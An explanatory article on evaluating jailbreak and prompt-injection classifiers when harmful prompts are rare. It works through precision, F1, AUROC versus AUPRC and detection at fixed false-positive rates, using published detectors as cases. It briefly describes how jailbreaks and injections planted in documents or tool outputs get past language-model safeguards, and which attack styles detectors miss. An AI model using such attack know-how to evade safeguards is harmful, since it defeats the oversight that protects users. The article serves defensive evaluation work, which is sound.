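# Evaluating jailbreak classifiers when harmful and benign prompts are unbalanced

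## What a jailbreak classifier is and where the imbalance comes from

A jailbreak classifier is a program that takes a prompt meant for a large language model (a text generator such as ChatGPT or Claude) and estimates whether the prompt is an attempt to get harmful output. Developers train language models to refuse requests for things like malware and weapon recipes, but users keep finding wordings that get past the refusals. A classifier adds a second check, which developers can retrain much more often than the language model. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have described how they screen production traffic, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design.

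Harmful prompts are usually much rarer than benign ones, which makes jailbreak classifiers hard to compare. A test set may hold thousands of benign prompts and only a hundred or so harmful ones, so some scores are calculated from very few examples. Several popular scores also change with the share of harmful prompts, even when the classifier stays the same.

### From prompt to decision

Most classifiers produce a score first and a decision second. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe detectors for cyberattack requests sent to Google's Gemini models. Their decision rule is the usual one:

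flag prompt x if s(x) > τ

Here s(x) is a score between 0 and 1 and τ is the threshold. Lowering τ catches more harmful prompts but also flags more benign ones, so one trained classifier allows a range of trade-offs, and someone has to choose among them.

Some classifiers output a yes or no instead of a score. For example, a developer can ask a general-purpose language model whether a prompt is an attack. With no threshold to adjust, the developer can only change the wording of the question, which affects the results a lot. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested four wordings with the same model on attacks hidden inside emails and other documents. One wording caught 11% of the attacks and flagged 1.4% of benign prompts, while another caught 93% and flagged 18.9%.

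### The main kinds of classifier

The simplest option is a small pretrained text model that is fine-tuned, or trained further, on labelled prompts. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a fine-tuned BERT model with 110 million parameters beat all seven alternatives tested, including standard classifiers that use word frequencies.

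Guard language models are bigger, often with billions of parameters, and their developers train them to classify text as safe or unsafe under a written policy. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) name Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and gpt-oss-safeguard as prominent examples, and fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard for Taiwanese usage. Qwen3Guard, which they also discuss, has a third class, "controversial". Anyone scoring it against two-way labels has to decide whether to count that class as safe or unsafe, and the choice changes every score.

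Probes use the protected model's activations, the internal numbers it already computes while processing a prompt. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of those numbers at each token (a word or piece of a word) and combines the results into a score. This adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model, against roughly 8 billion for running a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. But a probe needs access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for closed models.

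Developers also chain classifiers together. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a fine-tuned language model, which judges the reply along with the prompt. The final score for the traffic passed on is a weighted average of the probe's score and the language model's. An evaluator should normally treat such a cascade as one classifier, because only its final decision affects users.

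### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmful requests

A plainly harmful request asks for something forbidden without disguise, whereas a jailbreak adds a trick. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits a jailbreak into an exploit, the text that gets past the model's training, and a payload, the harmful question itself. A prompt injection hijacks the instructions of an application built on a language model, often through a document the application processes, and the user may be the victim. Fomin also distinguishes extraction attacks, which try to get hidden information, such as a password, out of the system.

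Dataset builders don't consistently separate jailbreaks from prompt injections or toxic prompts. Hawkins and colleagues use "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" for the same thing. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gave each prompt from a public chatbot demo two labels, one for toxicity and one for jailbreaking. Later users often want a single safe/unsafe label, and *CourtGuard* (2026) identifies merging the two labels as a source of systematic disagreement, especially where the chatbot refused the jailbreak.

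The definition of "harmful" used to label a test set can reverse the ranking of two detectors. In Fomin's tests, Llama Guard flagged 97.4% of plainly harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks, while a detector from the company ProtectAI flagged none of the plainly harmful requests and 73.6% of the jailbreaks.

The arithmetic is the same for jailbreaks, attacks and harmful requests, so a harmful prompt, or positive, is any prompt that the dataset labels as one of these. A benign prompt, or negative, is one that the classifier should let through.

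### Counts and rates

With the threshold fixed, every test prompt falls into one of four groups, and all the basic rates are calculated from those four counts. In an invented example, two classifiers, A and B, are tested on the same 1,000 prompts, 100 harmful and 900 benign.

| Quantity | Definition | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | harmful, flagged | 90 | 85 |
| False negatives (FN) | harmful, not flagged | 10 | 15 |
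| False positives (FP) | benign, flagged | 18 | 9 |
| True negatives (TN) | benign, not flagged | 882 | 891 |
| True positive rate (TPR), or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% | 85% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 2% | 1% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 83.3% | 90.4% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all prompts | 97.2% | 97.6% |

Prevalence is the share of all prompts that are harmful, (TP + FN) / all prompts, which is 10% here. A classifier's operating point is its TPR and FPR at one threshold. Classifier A has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, and classifier B has a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 1%. Precision depends on prevalence as well as the operating point, because more benign prompts produce more false alarms at the same FPR.

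Accuracy is the score most likely to mislead here. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts from forums, prompt-sharing sites and existing datasets, of which 1,405 are jailbreaks and 13,735 are not. A classifier that flags nothing would be right on all 13,735 non-jailbreaks, for an accuracy of 13,735 / 15,140 = 90.7%, but its TPR would be zero. One word-frequency model that Hawkins and colleagues trained, mostly on this same collection, caught 84.8% of jailbreaks and had a mean accuracy of 88.7%. On test data with the collection's original balance, that accuracy would be lower than the accuracy from flagging nothing.

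### Splits, runs and seeds

Researchers split their data into three sets before they compute any of this. They use the training set to fit the classifier, the validation set to choose the threshold and other settings, and the test set to compute the reported scores. Kramár and colleagues make sure that no prompt appears in more than one set.

A run is one complete pass of splitting or sampling the data, training (if any), and testing. Much of a run is random, and the seed is the number that fixes the random choices so that someone else can repeat them. The seed controls different things in different papers. Hawkins and colleagues did 30 runs in which each seed changed both the split and the model's starting parameters. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 seeds on the same data and kept the one with the lowest validation error.

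### Three imbalances

People say "the data are imbalanced" about three different things, and the Gemini work of Kramár and colleagues happens to show all of them.

The ratio of attack prompts to benign ones in the training data affects what the classifier learns and where its scores fall. Researchers can change this ratio by dropping or adding examples, or keep it and give the scarcer class more weight during training. In *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use weighting to train MLJailDe, a detector covering 11 languages. Their training data contain 1,969 attack prompts and 1,206 benign ones.

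The balance of harmful and benign prompts in the test data doesn't affect the trained classifier, but it changes the measured accuracy and precision and determines how many harmful prompts are used to calculate the TPR. The test sets whose sizes Kramár and colleagues list contain about 20,500 attack prompts and 33,900 benign ones in total, so benign prompts outnumber attack prompts, the reverse of the training mix. They compute an error rate for each test set separately, so a large set doesn't outweigh a small one.

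Researchers can't choose the balance of harmful and benign prompts in deployment traffic, but that balance helps determine what share of a classifier's flags are false alarms. Kramár and colleagues account for it in their overall error by weighting the false positive rate on ordinary benign prompts ten times as heavily as the miss rate on attacks. Balancing the training data doesn't change the balance of traffic, and you can't tell from a good score on a half-and-half test set how precise the flags will be in deployment.

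Published datasets cover the entire range of balances between harmful and benign prompts. The figures attributed to Fomin in the table describe the dataset versions used in that study, some of which are subsamples. Counts marked "about" are calculated from a published percentage.

| Dataset | What counts as harmful | Harmful | Benign | Share harmful | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly 15k | nothing (benign only) | 0 | 10,000 | 0% | Fomin |
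| ToxicChat | jailbreaking label | about 178 | about 9,988 | 1.75% | Lin and colleagues |
| ToxicChat | toxicity label | about 722 | about 9,444 | 7.1% | Lin and colleagues |
| TWGuard data | unsafe prompt | 1,302 | 16,832 | 7.2% | Chu and colleagues |
| Do Anything Now | jailbreak | 1,405 | 13,735 | 9.3% | Shen and colleagues |
| JailbreaksOverTime | jailbreak | 3,900 | 19,650 | 16.6% | Piet and colleagues |
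| MLJailDe data | jailbreak | 1,239 | 2,232 | 35.7% | Jiang and colleagues |
| WildJailbreak | jailbreak | about 2,000 | about 210 | 90.5% | Fomin |
| BIPIA | prompt injection | about 14,300 | about 700 | 95.3% | Fomin |
| AdvBench | plainly harmful request | 520 | 0 | 100% | Fomin |

Researchers can't measure both a true positive rate (TPR) and a false positive rate (FPR) on a dataset with only one class, so they pool it with others. Pooling adds a risk that the classifier learns to recognise which dataset a prompt came from instead of whether it is an attack.

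These shares mostly reflect where the builders looked. Shen and colleagues found 25 jailbreaks among 3,930 prompts on one sharing site, but counted all 225 prompts from a jailbreaking forum as jailbreaks. Adding another such forum would raise the 9.3%. Piet and colleagues consider the labels in this collection inaccurate and its benign prompts unrepresentative of ordinary chatbot use. Three people who checked a sample of 400 prompts for Shen and colleagues agreed almost perfectly with one another, but their agreement doesn't show that the labels on the other 14,740 are accurate.

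### How common are harmful prompts in real traffic?

No large provider appears to have published a measurement of how common jailbreaks are in its traffic. Piet and colleagues consider it infeasible for outsiders even to test a detector on such traffic because of privacy restrictions.

Providers do sometimes publish a flag rate, which is a different quantity:

flag rate = prevalence × TPR + (1 − prevalence) × FPR

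The system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on production traffic in December 2025. That rate alone isn't enough to calculate the prevalence of attacks, the FPR or the share of attacks caught. If nearly all the traffic was benign, the FPR was at most about 0.05%, but the prevalence could be well above or below that figure, depending on how many attacks the system missed and how many of its flags were wrong. Anthropic's plain-language summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, whereas the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The earlier *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) similarly reports that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations, but doesn't report how many were attacks.

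Public chat logs come closer to showing how common jailbreaks are. Lin and colleagues report a 1.75% jailbreaking share, which is probably the closest figure to a measured prevalence, but it comes from two weeks of one open demo in spring 2023, and they labelled part of the data to enrich the test set. *WildChat* (2024), a log of a million ChatGPT conversations, includes counts for seven well-known jailbreak prompts but no overall share.

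*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) pooled 2.2 million public conversations. About 5.0% had a user message above an automatic toxicity threshold, and 1.6% also had a toxic reply, which the paper counts as a successful jailbreak. Toxicity is a poor proxy for jailbreaking. A politely worded jailbreak can score below the threshold, and in the *WildChat* logs one moderation tool flagged 88.51% of toxic user messages for sexual content.

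The Taiwanese data suggest that a prevalence borrowed from another dataset can be far off. Chu and colleagues started with 21,012 distinct prompts from a real chatbot, used software to pick out 930 suspicious ones, and found that 48 of those were unsafe. That is 0.23% of the original prompts, and probably an undercount, since nobody read the other 20,000. They then added 621 unsafe posts from a bulletin board and 633 unsafe prompts written by a language model, which brought the unsafe share of the finished dataset to 7.18%, in line with ToxicChat. This is about thirty times the share in the original prompts, yet either figure could arguably describe real use.

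Anyone choosing between A and B must do so without knowing the prevalence of harmful prompts they will face. A caught five more of the 100 harmful prompts, while B raised nine fewer false alarms on the 900 benign ones and scored 0.4 percentage points higher on accuracy. A different prevalence would change the accuracy comparison even if both operating points stayed the same. The differences may also be due to chance, since another split of the same data or another hundred harmful prompts might have reversed either result.

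## How the share of harmful prompts changes each score

Precision depends on prevalence, so two papers can correctly report very different precision for the same classifier. TPR and FPR don't depend on prevalence, because each is calculated from one class alone. A change in prevalence can also reverse which of two classifiers scores higher on some metrics.

### Precision

Take N prompts with prevalence p. N·p of them are harmful, and the classifier flags N·p·TPR of those. The other N·(1 − p) are benign, and it flags N·(1 − p)·FPR of those. Precision is the first number of flags divided by the total, and N cancels:

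precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

In *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, Bulgakov and Turchin (2026) apply the same formula to rare events such as cardiac arrests in hospital. They point out that precision approaches zero as p does, unless the FPR is extremely small.

For a classifier with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%, 100,000 prompts give these results:

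| Prevalence | Harmful prompts | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 47,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 95 | 999 | 9% |

Every row uses the same classifier. When half the test prompts are harmful, almost every flag is correct, but when only 0.1% are harmful, more than nine in ten flags are wrong.

The formula is easier to reason with as odds:

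precision / (1 − precision) = p / (1 − p) × TPR / FPR

Here TPR / FPR is 95, so a flag multiplies the odds that a prompt is harmful by 95. Raising the TPR from 95% to 100% would improve those odds by only about 5%, while halving the FPR would double them. For half of its flags to be correct at a prevalence of 0.1%, this classifier would need an FPR of about 0.095%, roughly a tenth of its current rate. The 0.05% flag rate on Claude traffic shows that production systems can work in this range.

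### Two classifiers that change places

Suppose we retest A and B on a larger set of 200 harmful and 2,000 benign prompts, and use these counts in place of the earlier ones. A catches 184 of the harmful prompts and raises 30 false alarms, for a TPR of 92% and an FPR of 1.5%. B catches 178 and raises 16 false alarms, for a TPR of 89% and an FPR of 0.8%. A has the higher TPR, but B has the lower FPR, so people usually look for a single score to choose between them.

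A popular choice is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN) = 2p·TPR / (p·TPR + p + (1 − p)·FPR)

On the actual test mix, where 9.1% of prompts are harmful, B scores higher than A, 0.904 to 0.889. Putting the same rates into the second form of the formula with p = 50% gives A the higher score, 0.951 to 0.938. At p = 1%, B scores higher again, 0.66 to 0.54.

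The ranking of A and B flips at a prevalence of about 16.6%, which is also the share of harmful prompts in JailbreaksOverTime. With these rates, B would score higher on the Do Anything Now collection, where 9.3% of prompts are harmful, and A would score higher on the MLJailDe data, where 35.7% are.

The number of extra false alarms A raises for each extra harmful prompt it catches depends on the share of prompts that are harmful. On the test set, A catches six more harmful prompts than B and raises 14 more false alarms, or 2.3 extra false alarms per extra catch. That ratio would be about 0.23 if half the prompts were harmful, 23 if 1% were, and 233 if 0.1% were.

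F1 applies a fixed rule to this price, and for this pair the lead passes to B once an extra catch costs more than about 1.2 extra false alarms. There is no particular reason why a developer should accept that rule. Whether 23 false alarms are worth one more stopped attack depends on the damage the attack could do and on what happens to a user whose prompt is flagged. A developer who can put rough costs on the two errors can skip F1 and compare expected costs per prompt:

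cost = p·(1 − TPR)·(cost of a miss) + (1 − p)·FPR·(cost of a false alarm)

At a prevalence of 1%, A is the better choice if a miss is more than about 23 times as bad as a false alarm. Bulgakov and Turchin take a similar approach in medicine, giving one weight to an event that nobody prevented and another to each preventive intervention.

### The other single-threshold scores

Two more scores are common in papers on imbalanced data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags and the share of benign prompts that it lets through:

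balanced accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the flags and the labels, with each coded as 0 or 1. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0 for one that flags at random:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

It is also equal to (TPR − FPR) × √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))), where q is the flag rate, so it depends on p as well. This is how A and B score at the three prevalences:

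| Score | A, 50% | B, 50% | A, 9.1% | B, 9.1% | A, 1% | B, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.984 | 0.991 | 0.860 | 0.918 | 0.383 | 0.529 |
| F1 | 0.951 | 0.938 | 0.889 | 0.904 | 0.540 | 0.664 |
| MCC | 0.907 | 0.887 | 0.878 | 0.894 | 0.588 | 0.682 |
| Accuracy | 0.953 | 0.941 | 0.979 | 0.983 | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.953 | 0.941 | 0.953 | 0.941 | 0.953 | 0.941 |

The ranking of A and B by MCC and by accuracy changes in the same direction as their ranking by F1. B has higher precision than A at every share of harmful prompts, because its ratio of TPR to FPR is 111 and A's is 61. When 1% of prompts are harmful, A's accuracy is 98.4%, lower than the 99% a classifier would get by flagging nothing.

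Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on p. It is the accuracy the classifier would have on an even mix of harmful and benign prompts, and it gives equal weight to flagging 1% of benign prompts and missing 1% of harmful ones. At a prevalence of 0.1%, there are 999 benign prompts for every harmful one. About 6% of A's flags would be right there, but its balanced accuracy would still be 95%. In *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, a report on a medical imaging competition, Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) also warn that a small false positive rate can produce an unmanageable number of false alarms. Because balanced accuracy stays the same when prevalence changes, it makes comparisons between papers easier, but it doesn't show whether a classifier is usable at your prevalence.

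### Areas under curves

F1 and the other scores above describe a classifier at one threshold. If the classifier outputs a score for each prompt, you can compute its rates at every threshold and draw a curve. The ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic) plots TPR against FPR, and the precision-recall curve plots precision against TPR.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. It doesn't depend on the share of harmful prompts, and a classifier that scores at random gets 0.5.

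The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) averages precision across all levels of recall. It depends on p because precision does, and a classifier that scores at random gets an AUPRC of p. An AUPRC of 0.5 is no better than chance when half the prompts are harmful, but it is fifty times the chance level when 1% are. It makes little sense to compare AUPRC values from test sets with different shares of harmful prompts.

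The scores sort as follows.

| Changes with prevalence | Stays the same |
|---|---|
| Precision | TPR and FPR |
| Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
| F1 | AUROC |
| MCC | TPR at a fixed FPR |
| AUPRC | |

### The dispute over AUROC and AUPRC

The usual advice is to prefer AUPRC when harmful prompts are rare. The argument is that FPR is calculated over the large number of benign prompts, so hundreds of false alarms barely change the ROC curve, and AUROC looks good even when most flags are wrong. Bulgakov and Turchin also warn that AUROC can mislead at low prevalence.

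McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that the advice is wrong as a general rule. Their first theorem writes both areas as averages over harmful prompts. For each harmful prompt, set the threshold t at that prompt's score and look at the FPR there:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) × average of FPR(t) / flag rate(t)

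AUROC and AUPRC both fall when benign prompts score higher than harmful ones. AUROC weights all such errors equally, but AUPRC divides each error's weight by the flag rate. The flag rate is small when the threshold is high, so errors near the top of the ranking lower AUPRC more.

A second theorem is about fixing one ranking error at a time. For example, suppose ten prompts are ranked from highest score to lowest, with harmful prompts in places 2, 3 and 8 and benign prompts everywhere else. The AUROC is 14/21 = 0.667, because 14 of the 21 harmful-benign pairs are in the right order. Swapping places 1 and 2 fixes one pair, as does swapping places 7 and 8, so either swap alone raises the AUROC to 0.714. The AUPRC, computed as the average of the precision at each harmful prompt, starts at 0.514. Swapping places 1 and 2 raises it to 0.681, while swapping places 7 and 8 instead raises it only to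 0.532.

McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on which errors matter most, not on class imbalance. They recommend AUROC when nobody knows yet how the classifier will be used, and also when misses are the worse error, as in early cancer screening. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are much worse than misses and fairness between groups isn't a concern, for example when choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests. They answer the complaint that AUROC looks too high by saying that the absolute level doesn't matter when you compare two models on the same data.

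The fairness concern comes from a third theorem. If positives are rare enough in one group compared with another, and the model's scores for that group are well calibrated, then the single fix that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly be in the other group. In simulations with prevalences of 5% and 1%, choosing among random changes by AUPRC worsened the ranking for the group with 1% prevalence. The effect on four real datasets was milder, and mixed where the groups had similar prevalences. A jailbreak classifier that covers several languages could plausibly have this problem if most of the known attacks are in English.

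They also traced how the advice spread by searching more than 1.5 million papers with the help of a language model. They found 424 that made the claim. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it. The most common misattribution was to Davis and Goadrich, who argued that the precision-recall *curve* can be more informative under imbalance but never said that the *area* under it is the better score.

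The mathematics here seems right, but it only partly justifies using AUROC for jailbreak classifiers. A filter that blocks prompts across all traffic needs a very low FPR, so we usually know that the worst errors are benign prompts near the top of the ranking. This favours AUPRC over AUROC for such a filter. AUROC is easier to justify than AUPRC for the first stage of a cascade, which can pass on several percent of traffic but can't recover an attack it misses. Both areas also average over thresholds that nobody would deploy. The part of the ROC curve below 1% FPR can contribute at most 0.01 to the area, so a detector could catch nothing in that range and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

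### TPR at a fixed low FPR

A more direct approach is to choose a tolerable false alarm rate, such as 1%, and measure the share of harmful prompts the classifier catches at that rate. Evaluators set the threshold so that 1% of the benign prompts score above it, and count the harmful prompts above it as caught. The result doesn't depend on prevalence and can be used directly in the precision formula. Choosing the threshold on the test data makes the result somewhat optimistic.

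Two detectors can have similar AUROCs but catch very different shares of attacks at a low FPR. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the documentation for a small open detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections, compares the detector with its first version, Prompt Guard 1, on a private jailbreak benchmark. AUROC rose from 0.987 to 0.998, while the share of attacks caught at 1% FPR rose from 21.2% to 97.5%. The theorem above explains how this can happen. At an AUROC of 0.987, an average of 1.3% of benign prompts score higher than a harmful prompt, so most of the attacks could score just below the threshold for 1% FPR.

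AUROC and TPR at 1% FPR can also move in opposite directions. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested detectors on the text that software tools return to an AI agent, where an attacker may have planted instructions. Adding the user's request to the input of one detector, Sheltron, raised its AUROC from 0.86 to 0.91 but cut its TPR at 1% FPR from 20.1% to 9.0%.

*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) did much to bring this measure into the field. It introduced a benchmark of prompt injections and benign prompts from chatbots and applications, along with a detector fine-tuned from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On about 24,000 evaluation prompts, the detector caught 65.3% of the attacks at 0.1% FPR, compared with 9.4% for Prompt Guard 1, the best earlier detector at that rate. Part of this lead probably comes from the training data. Jacob and colleagues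 used different source datasets for training and evaluation, but they generated many of the attacks in both from the same four templates, changing only the linking phrases. They also set the thresholds on the evaluation data, and write that they should have used the validation set.

Which detector ranks higher also depends on the FPR at which you compare them. Among the earlier detectors, InjecGuard had a much lower AUROC than Prompt Guard 1 (0.765 against 0.874) but a higher TPR at 1% FPR (20.4% against 12.8%). At 0.1% FPR, Prompt Guard 1 was ahead, 9.4% to 6.6%, and at 0.05% InjecGuard was ahead again. The reversals at these very low FPRs depend on very few benign prompts. With the 2,000 benign prompts in the example of A and B, an FPR of 0.1% would mean two false alarms.

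Some detectors can't reach a low FPR. Jacob and colleagues found no usable threshold that gave ProtectAI's first detector an FPR of 0.1%, and recorded its TPR as zero. Lowering Prompt Guard 1's FPR from 2.9% to 1% required raising its threshold from 0.5 to 0.99988, which also reduced its TPR from 22.8% to 12.8%.

If 0.1% of prompts were harmful, the PromptShield detector would have a precision of about 9% at a false positive rate of 1%, where it detects 94.8% of attacks. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its precision would be about 40%, but it would miss a third of the attacks.

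### The same detector on different test sets

Jacob and colleagues write that Meta had reported Prompt Guard 1 catching 71% of attacks at 1% FPR, but they measured 12.8%. The share of harmful prompts can't explain this gap, since it affects neither then true positive rate nor the FPR. The two evaluations used different prompts and possibly different scores. Prompt Guard 1 has separate outputs for jailbreaks and injections. Jacob and colleagues used only the jailbreak output, after the developers told them it was closer to their definition of an injection, while Liu added the two outputs together.

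Later measurements of both versions, all at 1% FPR, vary just as widely:

| Test set | Measured by | Prompt Guard 1 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private jailbreak benchmark | Meta | 21.2% | 97.5% |
| AgentDojo (agent tasks) | Liu | 9.5% | 69.4% |
| τ-bench (customer service tasks) | Liu | 2.9% | 57.9% |
| BIPIA (emails, tables, code) | Liu | 36.0% | 10.4% |

Prompt Guard 2 improves a lot on three of the four test sets but does worse on BIPIA. One likely reason is that Meta narrowed the definition of an attack to prompts that explicitly try to override earlier instructions. Many BIPIA attacks just ask for an unrelated task, and Liu found that nearly every detector misses those.

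At its default threshold, Prompt Guard 2 caught 48.5% of jailbreaks and 37.3% of indirect injections in Fomin's tests, with an FPR of 0.4%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Meta's 97.5%, which was measured at a 1% FPR, but they suggest that the private benchmark was easier.

The FPR at a given threshold also varies between datasets. Liu measured 0.6% for Prompt Guard 2 on benign AgentDojo outputs and 0.0% on τ-bench. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark built from long inputs such as papers for review and CVs, reports FPRs between 41% and 95% for the same detector. Part of the reason may be that Meta instructs users to split anything longer than 512 tokens into segments and scan each one, which gives a long document many chances to cause a false positive.

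False positives also add up when an application calls the classifier many times for one task. PIGuard, another detector in Liu's study, flagged 29.5% of benign AgentDojo outputs, but because a single flag can stop a task, it would have blocked 59.8% of the tasks. An FPR therefore needs a stated unit, such as outputs or tasks, and the precision formula works only if p and the two rates use the same unit.

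### Reweighting results to a stated prevalence

If a paper reports TPR and FPR, readers can use the formulas above to recompute precision, F1, MCC or accuracy at another prevalence. Readers who have the results for each prompt can instead weight the prompts, which also works for AUPRC. If p₀ is the share of harmful prompts in the test set and p is the target prevalence, each harmful prompt gets the weight p / p₀ and each benign prompt gets the weight (1 − p) / (1 − p₀). Readers then calculate each score from sums of these weights instead of counts of prompts.

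Weighting each harmful prompt by 0.11 and each benign prompt by 1.089 lowers the share of harmful prompts in A from 9.1% to 1%. The 184 true positives then count as 20.24, the 16 misses as 1.76 and the 30 false alarms as 32.67. Precision is 20.24 / (20.24 + 32.67) = 0.383 and F1 is 0.540, as in the table.

Many papers report only precision and recall, but you can calculate the FPR from these if the paper also gives the number of prompts in each class. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) tested two versions of Llama Guard on 724 adversarial and 16,573 benign prompts, a prevalence of 4.2%. The first version had a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.85, so it caught about 615 attacks. Those were 77% of its flags, so it also raised about 184 false alarms, an FPR of 1.1%. The second version had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.67,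 so its FPR was about 0.7%.

| Prevalence | F1, Llama Guard 1 | F1, Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2% (as tested) | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 1% | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 0.1% | 0.13 | 0.16 |

The numbers for A and B are invented, but the same reversal happens with real classifiers. The older Llama Guard is clearly ahead on the published test set, level when 1% of prompts are harmful, and behind when 0.1% are.

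Resampling is another way to reach a target prevalence. Jaspers and colleagues evaluated systems that look for early cancer in images of the oesophagus, using 23,176 negative and 3,232 positive test images. In each of 1,000 rounds, they kept all the negatives and drew enough positives, with replacement, to give 100 negatives for each positive. They reported the median precision at 90% recall and the areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves. Several of the 11 teams separated the two classes well overall, but precision stayed low for most of them. Resampling shows how much a score varies between draws, while weighting uses every positive and adds no random noise.

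Both methods assume that the harmful and benign prompts in deployment are each like those in the test set, and that only their balance differs. This assumption can fail badly, as it did for Prompt Guard 2 on long documents, where no choice of p would have predicted the results. Reweighting also adds no information about the harmful prompts, so A's TPR is still estimated from 200 of them, whatever prevalence you use.

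Since nobody knows the prevalence of attacks in most traffic, it makes sense to report TPR and FPR first, then precision at two or three stated prevalences. At a prevalence of 1%, precision would be 38% for A and 53% for B. At 0.1%, it would be 6% for A and 10% for B.

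## Repeated random sampling

Classifier A's TPR of 92% comes from one set of 200 harmful prompts, and another set from the same source would give a somewhat different TPR. To account for this, researchers often repeat the random selection many times and average the scores. "Repeated random sampling" refers to two ways of doing this, which measure different things.

Repeated random splitting uses a new training set and test set in each run, and researchers normally retrain the classifier each time. Repeated undersampling uses the same harmful prompts in every run, along with a new random subset of the same number of benign prompts.

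### Repeated random splitting

This procedure estimates how well a training recipe works on prompts like those in the pool.

1. Fix the pool of labelled prompts, the share that goes into the test set (often 20%) and the number of runs.
2. Shuffle the pool with the first seed and cut it into a training part and a test part.
3. Train the classifier from scratch on the training part, and choose the threshold on validation prompts from that same part.
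4. Score the test part, and record the TPR, the FPR and any other scores.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with a new seed for each run, then report the mean and standard deviation of each score.

The training and test prompts change from run to run, and the model's random starting parameters usually do too. The prompt pool, its labels, the training recipe and the split proportions stay the same.

Repeated random sampling is also called "repeated holdout" or "Monte Carlo cross-validation" (*Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, 2018). Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, also use "repeated random subsampling", which is easy to confuse with undersampling. According to *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009), every kind of cross-validation averages scores from single splits, and the kinds differ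 only in how researchers choose the splits. A large pool has too many possible splits to try them all, so in repeated random sampling researchers try a random sample of them.

The Do Anything Now collection has 1,405 harmful and 13,735 benign prompts. If each run randomly assigns 20% of the prompts to the test set, an average test set has 281 harmful prompts and 2,747 benign ones. With plain shuffling, the number of harmful prompts has a standard deviation of about 14 from run to run. A stratified tool such as scikit-learn's *StratifiedShuffleSplit* keeps the share of harmful prompts constant, but the test sets of different runs can still overlap. Any two test sets share about 20% of their prompts, and any two training sets share about 80%. After ten runs, about 11% of the prompts have never been in a test set. After thirty, only about 19 prompts have never been in one, while the average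 prompt has been in six test sets.

Baygin and colleagues point out that this overlap makes the runs dependent. A standard test that assumes independence will therefore be overconfident. *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (2020) includes a correction by Nadeau and Bengio that enlarges the variance to account for the dependence. The same problem affects the simpler method of counting the splits that A and B each win. Winning 28 of 30 splits is much weaker evidence for A than winning on 28 of 30 separate datasets.

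With a 50% test share, each classifier trains on only half the data, so it will tend to score worse than a final classifier trained on all of it. With a 10% share, each run has only about 140 harmful test prompts, so the TPR varies more between runs. More runs make the average less dependent on any one split, but they add no new prompts to the pool.

### Repeated undersampling

Repeated undersampling makes the test set balanced, and in its simplest form it involves no training.

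1. Keep every harmful prompt.
2. Draw an equal number of benign prompts at random, without replacement.
3. Score this balanced set with the classifier, and record the results.
4. Put the benign prompts back, and repeat steps 2 and 3 with a new seed for each run.
5. Average the results over the runs.

Only the selection of benign prompts varies. On the same collection, each draw uses 1,405 / 13,735 = 10.2% of the benign prompts, so any one benign prompt has an 89.8% chance of missing a given draw. After m draws, the expected share of benign prompts that have appeared at least once is

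share reached = 1 − (1 − 1,405 / 13,735)^m

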